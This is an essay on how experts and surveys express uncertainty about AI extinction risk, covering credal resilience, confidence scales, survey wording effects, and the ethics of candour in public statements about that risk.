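Suppose a newcomer and a veteran both put the chance that a machine fails on its next run at 10%. Statisticians often describe a belief about an unknown failure rate with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters work much like counts of past failures and successes. With Beta(*a*, *b*), the chance of failure on the next run is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and each new failure adds 1 to *a*. If the newcomer's belief is Beta(1, 9) and the veteran's is Beta(100, 900), one more failure raises the newcomer's estimate to 2/11, or 18.2%, and the veteran's to 101/1001, or 10.1%.

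| | Newcomer, Beta(1, 9) | Veteran, Beta(100, 900) |
|---|---|---|
| chance that the next run fails | 10% | 10% |
| the same chance after one failure | 18.2% | 10.1% |
| the same chance after ten successes instead | 5.0% | 9.9% |
| chance that the next two runs both fail | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| range that holds the failure rate with 90% probability | 0.6% to 28% | 8.5% to 11.6% |

The veteran and the newcomer both have an exact credence in everything the table lists, so neither needs a committee. They would accept the same odds on the next run, but the newcomer thinks two failures in a row are nearly twice as likely as the veteran does. Nobody could tell their views apart if they said only "it'll probably be fine", or if they gave only the figure of 10%.

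Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, recommends giving your best guess and saying how far more thought might move it. If your best guess is 0.37 and you are very unsure of it, he thinks saying "roughly 0.4" or "fairly unlikely" throws information away. He recommends saying "0.37" and adding that another hour of thought would probably move it up or down by a factor of two. An AI researcher could say, "10% by 2036, but a week of reading might take me to 5% or 20%."

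A statement like this shouldn't predict that the estimate will rise or fall on average. The newcomer has a 10% chance of moving to 18.2% after the next run and a 90% chance of moving to 9.1%, which average 10%. A researcher who says 10% but expects a week's reading to leave her at 30% on average should say 30% now. If she says 10% and expects to end up at either 5% or 20%, she must think 5% is twice as likely as 20% for the average to be 10%.

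Lewis's advice is harder to follow for extinction than for machines. An editor of the EA Forum's *Credal resilience* page remarks that the idea is easy to illustrate with a repeated process, but that its most important uses are for one-off events. With extinction there are no runs to count, and the researcher has to guess how far her own estimate would move. That also depends on what prompts her to reconsider, since an hour's thought, a new experiment and a talk with a well-informed critic could have very different effects. But others can check a claim about a week's reading, because she can do the reading and report where she ends up.

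His advice also assumes that the speaker has a best guess. Someone looking at the stranger's bag could say "45%, though I'd change it at the slightest prompting", but if 30% and 60% seemed just as good to her, she picked 45% only to have something to say. She would do better to give the range outside which figures start to seem wrong. Resilience also doesn't explain why people prefer to bet on red in Ellsberg's marble example. The chance of blue is still one third on average, so if resilience were the only difference, people should be just as happy to bet on blue.

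A credence can also be resilient without good evidence behind it, as a fanatic's extremely resilient credences show. The AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament mostly stuck to their figures even though the two groups were far apart, so good evidence can't explain the firmness of both groups. A speaker who says her figure is unlikely to move should also say why.

### Likelihood and confidence on separate scales

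Intelligence analysts and climate scientists report the quality of their evidence separately from the likelihood of an event. *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) in 2015, sets the rules for American intelligence analysts. They express likelihood in terms with fixed percentage ranges, so "likely" means 55–80%. Confidence describes the basis for that judgement, including how much source material the analyst has, how good it is and how well she understands the topic. She must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

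The ban on stating confidence and likelihood in the same sentence makes sense, because a sentence such as "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" is hard to follow when read quickly. According to the National Intelligence University, questions from senior officials showed that such sentences confused them. Under ICD 203, the analyst would write that an attack is unlikely, then say in a separate sentence that she has high confidence in this judgement because several reliable sources support it.

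High confidence is compatible with any probability. Anyone who knows the rules of a lottery can be very confident that a ticket has a one-in-ten-million chance of winning. An analyst who hears from a single untested informant that a minister will resign tomorrow may think the resignation 70% likely but have low confidence in that figure.

In the UN climate panel's *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) tell authors to rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, and to combine these into a level of confidence from "very low" to "very high". They warn against reading that level as a probability. They also say that authors shouldn't use "about as likely as not", which means 33–66%, to express a lack of knowledge.

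The climate panel and the intelligence agencies differ on what to do when evidence is poor. Intelligence analysts still have to give a likelihood, with low confidence, and under ICD 203 they should not avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. The climate panel normally expects its authors to have high confidence before they state a likelihood. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report the state of the evidence and agreement without giving a level of confidence or a probability.

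An IPCC-style report would almost certainly describe AI extinction as having "limited evidence, low agreement" and give no number. This is probably the best precedent for refusing to give one. But the rule is for a panel that speaks for a whole field. Hubinger's "I personally think" makes clear that he speaks only for himself, so low agreement among researchers is no reason for him to withhold his view. The same guidance also encourages authors to give information about unlikely outcomes with severe consequences, with numbers where possible.

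Everyday speech often mixes up how likely something is with how strong the evidence for it is. "I'm fairly confident that AI will go well" sounds like a probability of perhaps 80%, but it may also suggest that the speaker has good evidence. A researcher who estimates an 80% chance of a good outcome from very thin evidence could truthfully use those words to express her estimate, but they could mislead people about her evidence. She would be clearer if she said, "Probably, but I have very little to go on."

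### What "broadly optimistic" could mean

If people have exact credences, someone who is "broadly optimistic" about AI has a credence in catastrophe below some unstated limit. "Broadly" might mean that new evidence would easily change her credence, or that she expects some harm along the way. The newcomer and the veteran could both say they are broadly optimistic about their machine.

If a person's vague belief is a set of probabilities, it is strictly true to call her an optimist only when every probability in the set is on the optimistic side of some dividing line. If that line is 50%, someone whose range for catastrophe is 5% to 30% is an optimist. Someone whose range is 20% to 70% would be claiming more than she believes if she called herself an optimist or a pessimist, even though the midpoint of her range is 45%. To defend "optimist" by saying that most of her range is below 50%, she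 would have to decide how much weight to give each probability. She could then use those weights to average the range into the single number she said she didn't have.

A vague belief is therefore a good reason to avoid a single figure but a weak reason to use only words. The woman at 5% to 30% can say "somewhere between about 5% and 30%, and I couldn't defend any one figure over the others." That describes her belief just as faithfully as "fairly confident that it'll go well", and it tells listeners much more, since "fairly confident" would also fit someone at a firm 10% or between 30% and 45%. She needs the "about" because she has no more reason to stop at exactly 30% than to choose exactly 10%. If the same decision is best at every figure in the range, listeners may not need her to narrow it.

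A range still leaves out part of what she believes. Suppose her committee puts the risk at 10% to 40% if companies race, and every member thinks that slowing down would halve it. With a slowdown, her range is 5% to 20%. The ranges overlap, so a listener who heard only the ranges couldn't tell that she is sure a slowdown would help. She has to add that it would halve the risk, which she can say without knowing how large the risk is.

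## How much does the way of asking change the answer?

Someone with only a vague belief about AI catastrophe may make up a number on the spot when a survey asks for a percentage. One warning sign would be an answer that changes when the question changes in a way that shouldn't matter. Researchers can look for this by randomly assigning different versions of a question to comparable people. If the people differ as well as the wording, it is hard to tell which caused a gap in the answers.

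### Three versions of one question

The best-known survey is the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, for which the research group AI Impacts polled 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. They answered in October 2023, and AI has advanced so much since then that their answers are a poor guide to what researchers think now. But they are still useful for studying how the questions affect the answers.

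About half of the respondents, 1,321 people, gave a probability that future AI advances would end in "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%, the same as for another group whose question added "within the next 100 years". A third group gave a median probability of 10% that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome.

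The third answer should be no higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the difference comes from the wording or from chance. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. People often judge a detailed story more likely than its outcome alone, even though adding details can only make the story less likely.

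The doubling probably overstates the difference, because people favour round numbers. Suppose nobody answers 6%, 7%, 8% or 9%. Then the median is 5% if 51% of respondents say 5% or less, but 10% if only 49% do, so two respondents in a hundred could double the median by changing their answers.

The hundred-year limit did not change the median. Perhaps respondents thought any catastrophe would come within a century, or paid little attention to the time limit.

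The 5% has also stayed the same across surveys. AI Impacts got it in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though the expected date of human-level AI became one to five decades earlier between the last two surveys. This may reflect a settled view, since the risk needn't grow just because the technology arrives sooner. But people may also write 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", in which case their answer would stay the same through quite large changes in how worried they were. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and said results were coming soon, but researchers writing in November 2026 were still using the 2023 answers.

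### Percentages and odds

A change of format had a far larger effect in a Forecasting Research Institute test described in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Respondents first read examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than under the usual prompt. A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

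Both formats could have influenced the answers through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen or been led to think of. A request for a percentage makes people think of whole numbers from 0 to 100, and the smallest above zero is 1%. The lightning example suggests a probability thousands of times smaller. The researchers changed the examples and the format together, so it is unclear which mattered more.

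AI Impacts doubts that this undermines the 5%. If someone's real guess was 0.0001% and she felt obliged to enter a whole number, she would enter 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why she would enter 5. This argument is convincing for people who already have a tiny number in mind, but less convincing for someone who only senses that the risk is small, because she might express the same feeling as 5% on one scale and as 1 in 10 million on the other.

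AI Impacts also points out that respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher figures. If careful thought showed that the risk was one in millions, their figures should have been lower. But people who conclude that a risk is negligible tend to stop thinking about it, so those who continue may not be typical.

The superforecasters in the tournament are better evidence that people can give small probabilities without going to extremes. Their median of 0.38% is well below 5%, but it is tens of thousands of times higher than 1 in 20 million. Only one experiment seems to have found the enormous drop, so it is too early to treat everyone's percentages as a product of the question's format. Still, the result is a good reason to ask people for both a percentage and odds, and to let them reconsider if the two don't match.

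### Medians and means

Even when everyone has answered the same question, a reporter can choose between two quite different averages. The 1,321 researchers had a median of 5% but a mean of 16.2%. Ten imaginary respondents show how this happens. Suppose they answer

0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%.

The median is 5% and the mean is 16.4%. The last two people account for almost three quarters of the mean. If the first four had said one in a million, the median would still be 5% and the mean would fall only to 16.0%. So people's trouble with very small probabilities hardly affects either average, even though it could make one person's answer wrong by a factor of thousands.

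The median better describes a typical respondent. The mean reflects how worried the most worried people are, which matters if they might be right, but a few careless answers of 90% can raise it. Neither average shows how much the respondents disagreed. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, which a reader couldn't infer from "AI researchers say 5%."

Readers can also mistake the headline figure of 5% for the chance of human extinction. AI Impacts acknowledges that some respondents wrote about other severe harms, and that everyone dying may account for only a small share of the 5%.

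### The same question to different people

Surveys of other groups have produced much higher numbers. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk polled the attendees, who were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields. Among the 59 who agreed to publication, the median answer was 25% and the mean 34%, with a range of 5% to 95%.

A month later, a Harvard audience gave even higher estimates at a talk by Nate Soares, the president of a research institute that warns about superintelligence, on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who filled in an anonymous survey both before and after the talk. They chose one of seven bands, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", instead of writing down a number. The table gives their answers from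 before the talk and includes the language models discussed below.

| Who answered | Period or condition | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | none | 5% | 16.2% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, 2026 | before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |
| 89 people at Harvard, 2026 | AI companies largely unimpeded | 40–60% | 50.5% |
| 241 language models, 2026 | none | 10% | 10.2% |

The Harvard audience also answered a different question from the researchers, so the results don't show that it was ten times as worried. The audience had to assume that companies would develop AI largely without outside interference, which rules out futures in which governments step in. The lowest band was labelled "very unlikely or impossible", so someone who put the risk at 4% but thought it perfectly possible may have chosen the next band up. The middle band, "roughly a coin flip", was a natural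 choice for people who had no idea. The audience answered more than two years after the researchers, and AI had progressed a great deal in between.

The summit question also differs in not mentioning AI, so a respondent could have included nuclear war. Two attendees' totals depend heavily on what they took "disempowerment" to mean. One put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment considerably more likely, and the other didn't count disempowerment if human preferences still shaped the future.

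Even so, most of the gap probably comes from who was surveyed. People rarely become leaders in preventing a catastrophe that they consider very unlikely, and sceptics had little reason to attend an evening talk about a book with "everyone dies" in its title. Kestin and Soares also included a question from other polls, about whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% of their respondents agreed, compared with 70% of 1,001 American voters in 2023 and about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The wording was identical, so the differences must come from the people, the date and the setting.

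The 2022 tournament allows a cleaner comparison because the experts and superforecasters answered the same question in the same months. The experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of answers across the whole tournament ranged from about one in a million to 37%. No change of wording within AI Impacts' survey produced differences nearly that large.

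Selection can also distort a survey of researchers, because most people ignore the invitation. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, offered payment, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about extinction would have no special reason to take part. About 15% took part. The median among respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines was also 5%, which is strong evidence that enthusiasts didn't produce the result. Women were less likely to respond and expected less extreme outcomes. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond, but gave higher risks. These biases would shift the results in different directions, and neither looks big enough to produce a 5% median among people who really think the risk is close to zero.

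### An hour at Harvard

The Harvard survey also shows how quickly people's answers can change. The median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band after about an hour of a short talk, a conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments, and audience questions. A newspaper that used the middle of each band could report a jump of 20 points. But the mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer.

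People who had heard only a little about the subject moved the most. Nine of those 15 chose a higher band and none chose a lower one, for an average rise of 12 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight kept the same band and two chose a lower one. This fits the idea of resilience, although ten experts are too few to support a firm conclusion, and some newcomers may have felt they should agree with the speaker.

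The newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose more than anyone else's, even though an hour's discussion had just moved their estimates a long way, which might have made them more cautious about the new ones. A confident respondent's estimate may therefore change more easily than a hesitant one's. Asking respondents the same question again a month later would be more useful than asking how sure they are.

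### Agreement among language models

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 language models AI Impacts' general question in November 2026. The middle 90% of their answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%, and the standard deviation was a fifth of that for the researchers' answers.

This looks like the stable number that surveys of people have failed to find, but Kauk doesn't think the models reached it independently. They mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Their training data may well include the published polls, which would make their answers agree, and developers' choices in training probably narrow the range further. Anyone who asks a chatbot before answering the next survey will be counting the old surveys again.

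The models' answers were also less steady than the headline result suggests, because Kauk ran each model five times and averaged the results. The correlation between single runs was 0.54, where 1 would mean that the models kept exactly the same positions relative to one another in every run. Single answers would therefore have varied roughly a quarter more than the averages did, though still far less than the researchers' answers.

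The typical estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. Letting models reason for longer hardly changed their estimates but raised the upper end of the ranges they gave. Kauk used a single English prompt, which included descriptions of four possible causes of catastrophe that the human respondents hadn't seen. Testing several wordings would show whether the models' 10% estimate changes less with the question than people's answers do.

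### Asking without a number

Some critics think that asking researchers about extinction steers them towards that answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses this complaint about the 2023 survey. An open question avoids the problem by letting people raise the subject themselves. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that University College London carried out in summer 2024. It analyses replies from 4,260 researchers, 3,718 of whom answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

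Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk. Malicious use was the most common concern, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly regard AI as a normal technology, and that surveys asking for probabilities of catastrophe hide the variety of their concerns.

The 3.4% is often contrasted with AI Impacts' median of 5%, but the two don't conflict, because the first is a share of people and the second is a probability. A researcher who puts extinction at 5% and thinks a flood of fake news is almost certain could easily name fake news as her greatest worry. Answers to the open question show what is most on people's minds, but not how likely they think anything is.

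The results of an open question also depend on how the answers are sorted, much as the results of a closed question depend on its wording. The researchers used 51 categories. "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" counted as existential risk, but the "eventual disempowerment of humans" went under disempowerment (1.0% of answers), and worries about alignment and control had their own category (4.0%). AI Impacts' question would cover much of all three. Together they make up at most 8.4% of answers, since some answers had more than one label, and combining them could move existential risk from sixteenth place to fourth. Misuse would still be well ahead if its various kinds were merged too, at nearly 25%.

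The same survey also asked researchers to choose from a list of possible harms, and using people's data without consent was among the three they chose most often. In the open answers, privacy and training data together made up about 5%. Some difference was to be expected, because the list allowed several choices while the open question asked for one. Still, the same people gave quite different impressions of what bothered them, in the same sitting.

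A low response rate affects open questions as much as closed ones. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors without offering payment and used the replies of about 4% of them. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey.

### Are words steadier?

Worry about AI looks much more common when people only have to agree with a statement. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% of AI experts agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". A researcher could agree with that whether she put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or 80%, and even if her main worry was job losses.

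The public's answers are just as hard to convert into numbers. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a YouGov survey in October 2025 found that 53% of 1,770 American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. People use "somewhat likely" for a wide range of probabilities, so the 53% may include some who put the chance below one half. The combined figure also doesn't show how many people chose "very likely".

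*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That is useful to a government deciding whether a slowdown would have support, but it is a poor guide to how likely the researchers think a catastrophe is. A researcher who puts the risk at 2% might want a slowdown because so much is at stake, while one who puts it at 40% might oppose a slowdown because she expects less careful companies to carry on.

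Verbal answers can look steadier than numerical ones. At Harvard, agreement that AI risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, while a third of the audience moved to a higher band of probability. But agreement had little room to rise, and the change is clearer in the share who agreed strongly, which rose from 73% to 85%.

Numerical surveys can hide vagueness too. In an earlier survey of people working on AI risk, one respondent answered two questions with ranges, 10% to 50% and 10% to 90%, and the organiser left that person off the chart. Allowing ranges would have kept this person's answers without forcing anyone to choose a single number.

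Asking for an answer in words avoids the discrepancy between percentages and odds only because the answer doesn't specify the size of the risk. Someone who would write 5% on one form and 1 in 20 million on another would probably tick "unlikely" for both estimates.

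## Why be candid about how confident one is, and what can it cost?

Candour means saying what you believe and how strongly, without softening or exaggerating it for effect. A researcher may tick "unlikely" only because it is the closest option on the form, but she is not being candid if she chooses a mild word to avoid frightening people or embarrassing her employer. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon accused senior people at AI companies of softening what they tell the press. According to Axios, many people then saw Evan Hubinger's reply as either a blunder or "fear marketing".

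### What listeners lose when speakers soften

Moore (2018) recalls a 1961 survey suggesting that 90% of doctors who diagnosed cancer would not tell the patient. Some feared, without good evidence, that patients would kill themselves, and others thought treatment was hopeless. Few people would defend those doctors today, because the patients had a right to know about a danger to their own lives even if nobody could remove it.

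People exposed to a risk from AI have a similar right to know what its makers believe. The comparison is imperfect, since a cancer diagnosis rests on tests and Hubinger's 10% rests on judgement. But AI companies, unlike doctors, help create the danger they describe, so their beliefs matter to the public even if they are wrong. If a company keeps developing AI while its head of alignment research puts the chance of extinction above 10%, people learn how much risk it is willing to take with their lives.

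Another argument for candor is that softened opinions are hard to use. Suppose three experts all put the risk at 5% but privately believe it is 5%, 10% and 25%. Their real average is about 13%. A listener who doesn't know how much each expert softened can't correct for it, so she can only accept all three estimates or raise them all. Raising them all is unfair to the expert who meant 5%. Other people's softening can therefore do honest optimists a lot of harm, because listeners who suspect it stop believing anyone who sounds reassuring.

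When members of a group keep quiet, the group can also misjudge what its members believe. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives an example in MIRI's 2025 piece *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest concern anyone raised was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official answered that he had much bigger worries. He already feared what the guests had been reluctant to tell him, that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

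Suppose ten employees are privately afraid, and each would admit it if a colleague did so first. Nobody speaks, so each wrongly concludes that the others aren't afraid. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. A single blunt post could prompt the other nine to speak, which may be roughly what happened when Hubinger and others followed Coxon.

But people who copy one another produce the same run of posts. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, describes "information cascades", in which people see many others endorse a belief and stop using their own judgement. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of people who see a warning is poor evidence that it is right. Jan Leike's similar post about resigning from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, while Coxon's drew over 100 million. Lichtenberg thinks public anger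 about data centres helped prepare the audience for Coxon's post.

One way to tell sincere fear from marketing is to check what people believed before they had anything to sell. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky was publishing papers about extinction from AI by 2008, when no AI company had a share price to boost. That is good evidence that the community's fear is sincere, though it doesn't show that everyone who has since voiced that fear is sincere, and a sincere belief may still be biased.

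### Soares's case for courage

Soares thinks many people who understand the danger are too timid, especially those who work on policy. He argues that listeners pick up on a speaker's embarrassment, so if you mention extinction as though it were a shameful thing to believe, they will treat it that way.

Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. A friend of his who helped draft the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial and that a milder version might have become law. Soares drew the opposite conclusion. He noticed that national politicians were treating AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry, and he thought the bill's mildness was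 partly to blame. Asking for annual paperwork looked "fishy" if the bill's supporters really believed everyone might die.

He concedes that the veto fits both accounts. His newer evidence is the response to his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which doesn't soften its message. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. The drafter admits being surprised by the endorsements, but adds that bluntness working in 2025 doesn't mean it would have worked in 2023.

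The endorsements show that some serious people will publicly support a blunt warning. They are weaker evidence that bluntness persuades better than caution, because nobody showed comparable readers a milder book. Soares also reports that most of the elected officials and AI workers they asked declined to comment, and that members of Congress who praised the book in private wouldn't do so in public. Whether candour persuades is a separate question from whether speakers owe it. Someone who was candid only because it persuaded people would have to stop if a poll showed that it didn't.

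Part of his advice also goes beyond candour. He suggests that people will take the threat more seriously if the speaker acts as if it is obvious. That is fine for someone who finds it obvious, but a woman who puts the risk at 10%, and worries about whether it should be 1%, would overstate her view by acting this way. She could still say firmly that she thinks a 10% risk is far too high.

### Hiding hope

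People who are more hopeful than they admit are just as obliged to be candid. Suppose a safety researcher's estimated probability of catastrophe falls from 30% to 5% after a new method works better than she expected. She still tells reporters that she is terrified, because she thinks regulators will relax and donors will leave if she sounds cheerful.

She may be right about the regulators, but she has made their decision for them, and 5% might have been enough for them to act on. People who trust her may also give up a career or decide against having children because of a fear she no longer shares. Her change of mind was also a sign that the method deserves attention, and other researchers miss it. If her employer had told her to hide a rise from 5% to 30%, she would see at once why that was wrong.

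The pressure on a speaker depends on her audience. Investors may find a high risk figure cranky, while frightened colleagues may find a low one naive or self-serving.

### Anonymous and signed estimates

If experts soften their estimates in public, we would expect them to give higher figures anonymously. The evidence on this is thin and mixed. In 2021 a MIRI employee ran an anonymous survey of people who research long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. Their median probability was 30%, and their mean 40%, that the future will be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. A researcher who collected such estimates ranked this survey roughly fourth highest out of about fifteen, and most of the others were public estimates from named people.

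That is weaker evidence than it seems that people soften their estimates in public, because three other anonymous surveys had produced notably lower figures for similar questions. One of them, with 75 respondents, had a median of 10%, even though it asked about existential catastrophe from AI of any kind.

Differences in who answered explain part of this gap. Of those who named an employer, MIRI staff made up 5 of 27 in the first survey and 1 of 43 in the second. The median answer among MIRI staff in the first survey was 70%. Without them and the people who named no employer, that survey's median was still 26%. The forms also differed, and the second offered fourteen possible answers below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal.

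One researcher noticed after two conversations that he had unintentionally given unusually low probabilities of advanced AI arriving within ten years to people he thought would be put off by high ones. His experience suggests that people sometimes soften their estimates without deciding to mislead, but it can't show how common this is. A proper test would ask comparable experts the same question and decide at random whose names to publish. Nobody seems to have done this for AI risk.

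### Fear, and what to do with it

In *The contagion of fear*, the computer engineer Bryan Cantrill (2026) argues that experts should be much slower to raise the alarm. When he was a first-year student, he and some friends walked into a crowded computer room the week before final exams and announced, as a joke, that a virus was spreading through the machines. People screamed, pulled out cables and lost their work. When he and his friends tried to take it back, some people didn't believe them.

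The story shows how fast fear spreads and how hard it is to undo. It differs from Hubinger's case because Cantrill knew there was no virus, while Hubinger believes what he wrote, but Cantrill's argument doesn't depend on the comparison. He says the public has to trust experts, because nobody can understand every technology, and that experts abuse this trust when they make extraordinary claims without extraordinary evidence. He adds that Coxon is not an expert on bioweapons or critical infrastructure, and that when many experts are frightened, their fear starts to look like evidence.

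He is right that speakers owe people their evidence as well as their conclusion, but his view that they should be most circumspect when the news is bad is harder to accept. If worried experts wait for strong evidence before they speak, and unworried ones don't, the public will hear a more cheerful mixture of opinion than the experts actually hold. Hubinger's candour in giving a figure, rather than just expressing "serious concerns", also made it easier to argue with him. Cantrill uses the figure to calculate a chance of more than one in ten that a newborn will die before middle school. He then explains why he disbelieves it, chiefly because AI can act on the physical world only through systems that people build and control.

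A reporter for Fortune (2026) made a more practical complaint about Coxon's post. She thought the post was more likely to cause anxiety than change because it named no project that anyone could shut down. That is a good reason to add specific proposals to a warning, but not to withhold the warning, since people who don't know about a danger won't ask for proposals.

The computer scientist Cal Newport was angry for a different reason. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he read the posts as an admission that Anthropic's staff think they are building a weapon of mass destruction and don't intend to stop. He called the rhetoric "deranged", endorsed a boycott of Anthropic and OpenAI, and suggested that Congress act next.

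Newport doesn't share the fear. In Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and that the companies are many key innovations away from one. He worries instead about AI agents that companies equip with hacking tools and leave to run for days without supervision. He considers this danger entirely avoidable and blames it on the companies' pursuit of superintelligence. (One reader doubted the "many innovations", given that the best models had gone from 2% to a complete solution of a hard reasoning test, ARC-AGI-3, within the year.)

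Newport's reaction shows how candour can harm the people who practise it. Hubinger admitted to a belief that the headline then called a threat. Other employees will have noticed, and some will say less next time. For the public, however, Newport's response counts in favour of the posts, because he learned what some of the builders believe, judged their conduct unacceptable and called for action. He could do all that while thinking their belief was false. The conduct he objects to would have been the same if the staff had kept quiet.

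### Can openness damage trust that science deserves?

In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, the philosopher Stephen John denies that scientists have any basic duty to be sincere, open or honest. He has in mind climate science, where the public learns mostly from institutions such as the IPCC. In *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, Figdor (2023) explains John's reasoning and then argues against it.

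According to John, a listener can rely on an institution if it makes only claims that meet its field's standards, and if those standards are good enough for her too. The private beliefs of its spokesman then don't matter. So a panel member can properly announce a consensus he disagrees with, and a scientist may act wrongly by announcing an unreviewed result he privately believes.

Openness can also backfire, because many people have a naive picture of science. For example, they may think dogmatism is always a fault, although a new theory often needs stubborn defenders while evidence is still being gathered. If they see how scientists really work, they may stop trusting conclusions that deserve trust. They may also mistake honesty about uncertainty for incompetence. John therefore thinks an overly precise claim could sometimes lead people to a true belief when an honest hedge would fail.

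John's point about sincerity is convincing for the IPCC, but it applies poorly to AI, where there is no consensus that Hubinger could report instead of his own opinion. John's argument still rules out passing off a private opinion as a finding of the field.

Figdor replies that people now choose among many competing sources, and that scientists can no longer count on automatic deference but can earn it back through openness. She is harsher about John's defence of useful dishonesty, which he illustrates with a shepherd who sees one wolf and cries that a pack is attacking. The townsfolk correctly conclude that the sheep are in danger and save them. Figdor objects that the shepherd has treated the townsfolk's beliefs as tools. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's position, calling it a form of paternalism.

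Like the researcher who hides her hope, the shepherd may get the response he wants once. But the townsfolk will find only one wolf when they reach the hill, and they will remember that the next time he calls.

John denies the duty of sincerity but proposes a rule against "wishful speaking", which Figdor explains as making poorly established claims to serve some purpose other than knowledge. In *Scientific deceit*, John (2018) applies the idea to medical research that drug companies manage from behind the scenes. The rule would also forbid the most tempting ways of misstating one's confidence about AI risk, such as an executive calling the risk negligible to help a share sale or a campaigner doubling her estimate to win a treaty.

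### Experiments on uncertainty and trust

Researchers can test whether people lose trust in experts who admit uncertainty. In the first of five experiments in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) gave 1,122 people a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Every text included a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. One group saw only this figure. Another also saw a range, such as "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". The last group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The table gives the average ratings.

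| What people read | How uncertain the figure seemed | Trust in the figure | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| figure only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| figure and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| figure and "some uncertainty" | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made people notice the uncertainty and barely lowered their trust. The vague statement lowered trust more, especially in the figure. Across the four online experiments, which involved 4,249 people, the range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.03. The vague statement lowered them by 0.55 and 0.21. Adding only the word "estimated" or "around" didn't lower trust, but readers didn't notice any uncertainty either, so a speaker who says "around 10%" shouldn't expect that word to tell listeners the figure is uncertain.

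One experiment used figures on migration, a subject on which the British disagree. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but they reacted to the stated uncertainty as everyone else did. In the last experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% alone, as "an estimated 3.9%", or with the range 3.7% to 4.1%. Trust in the figure and in the statisticians was about the same in all three groups.

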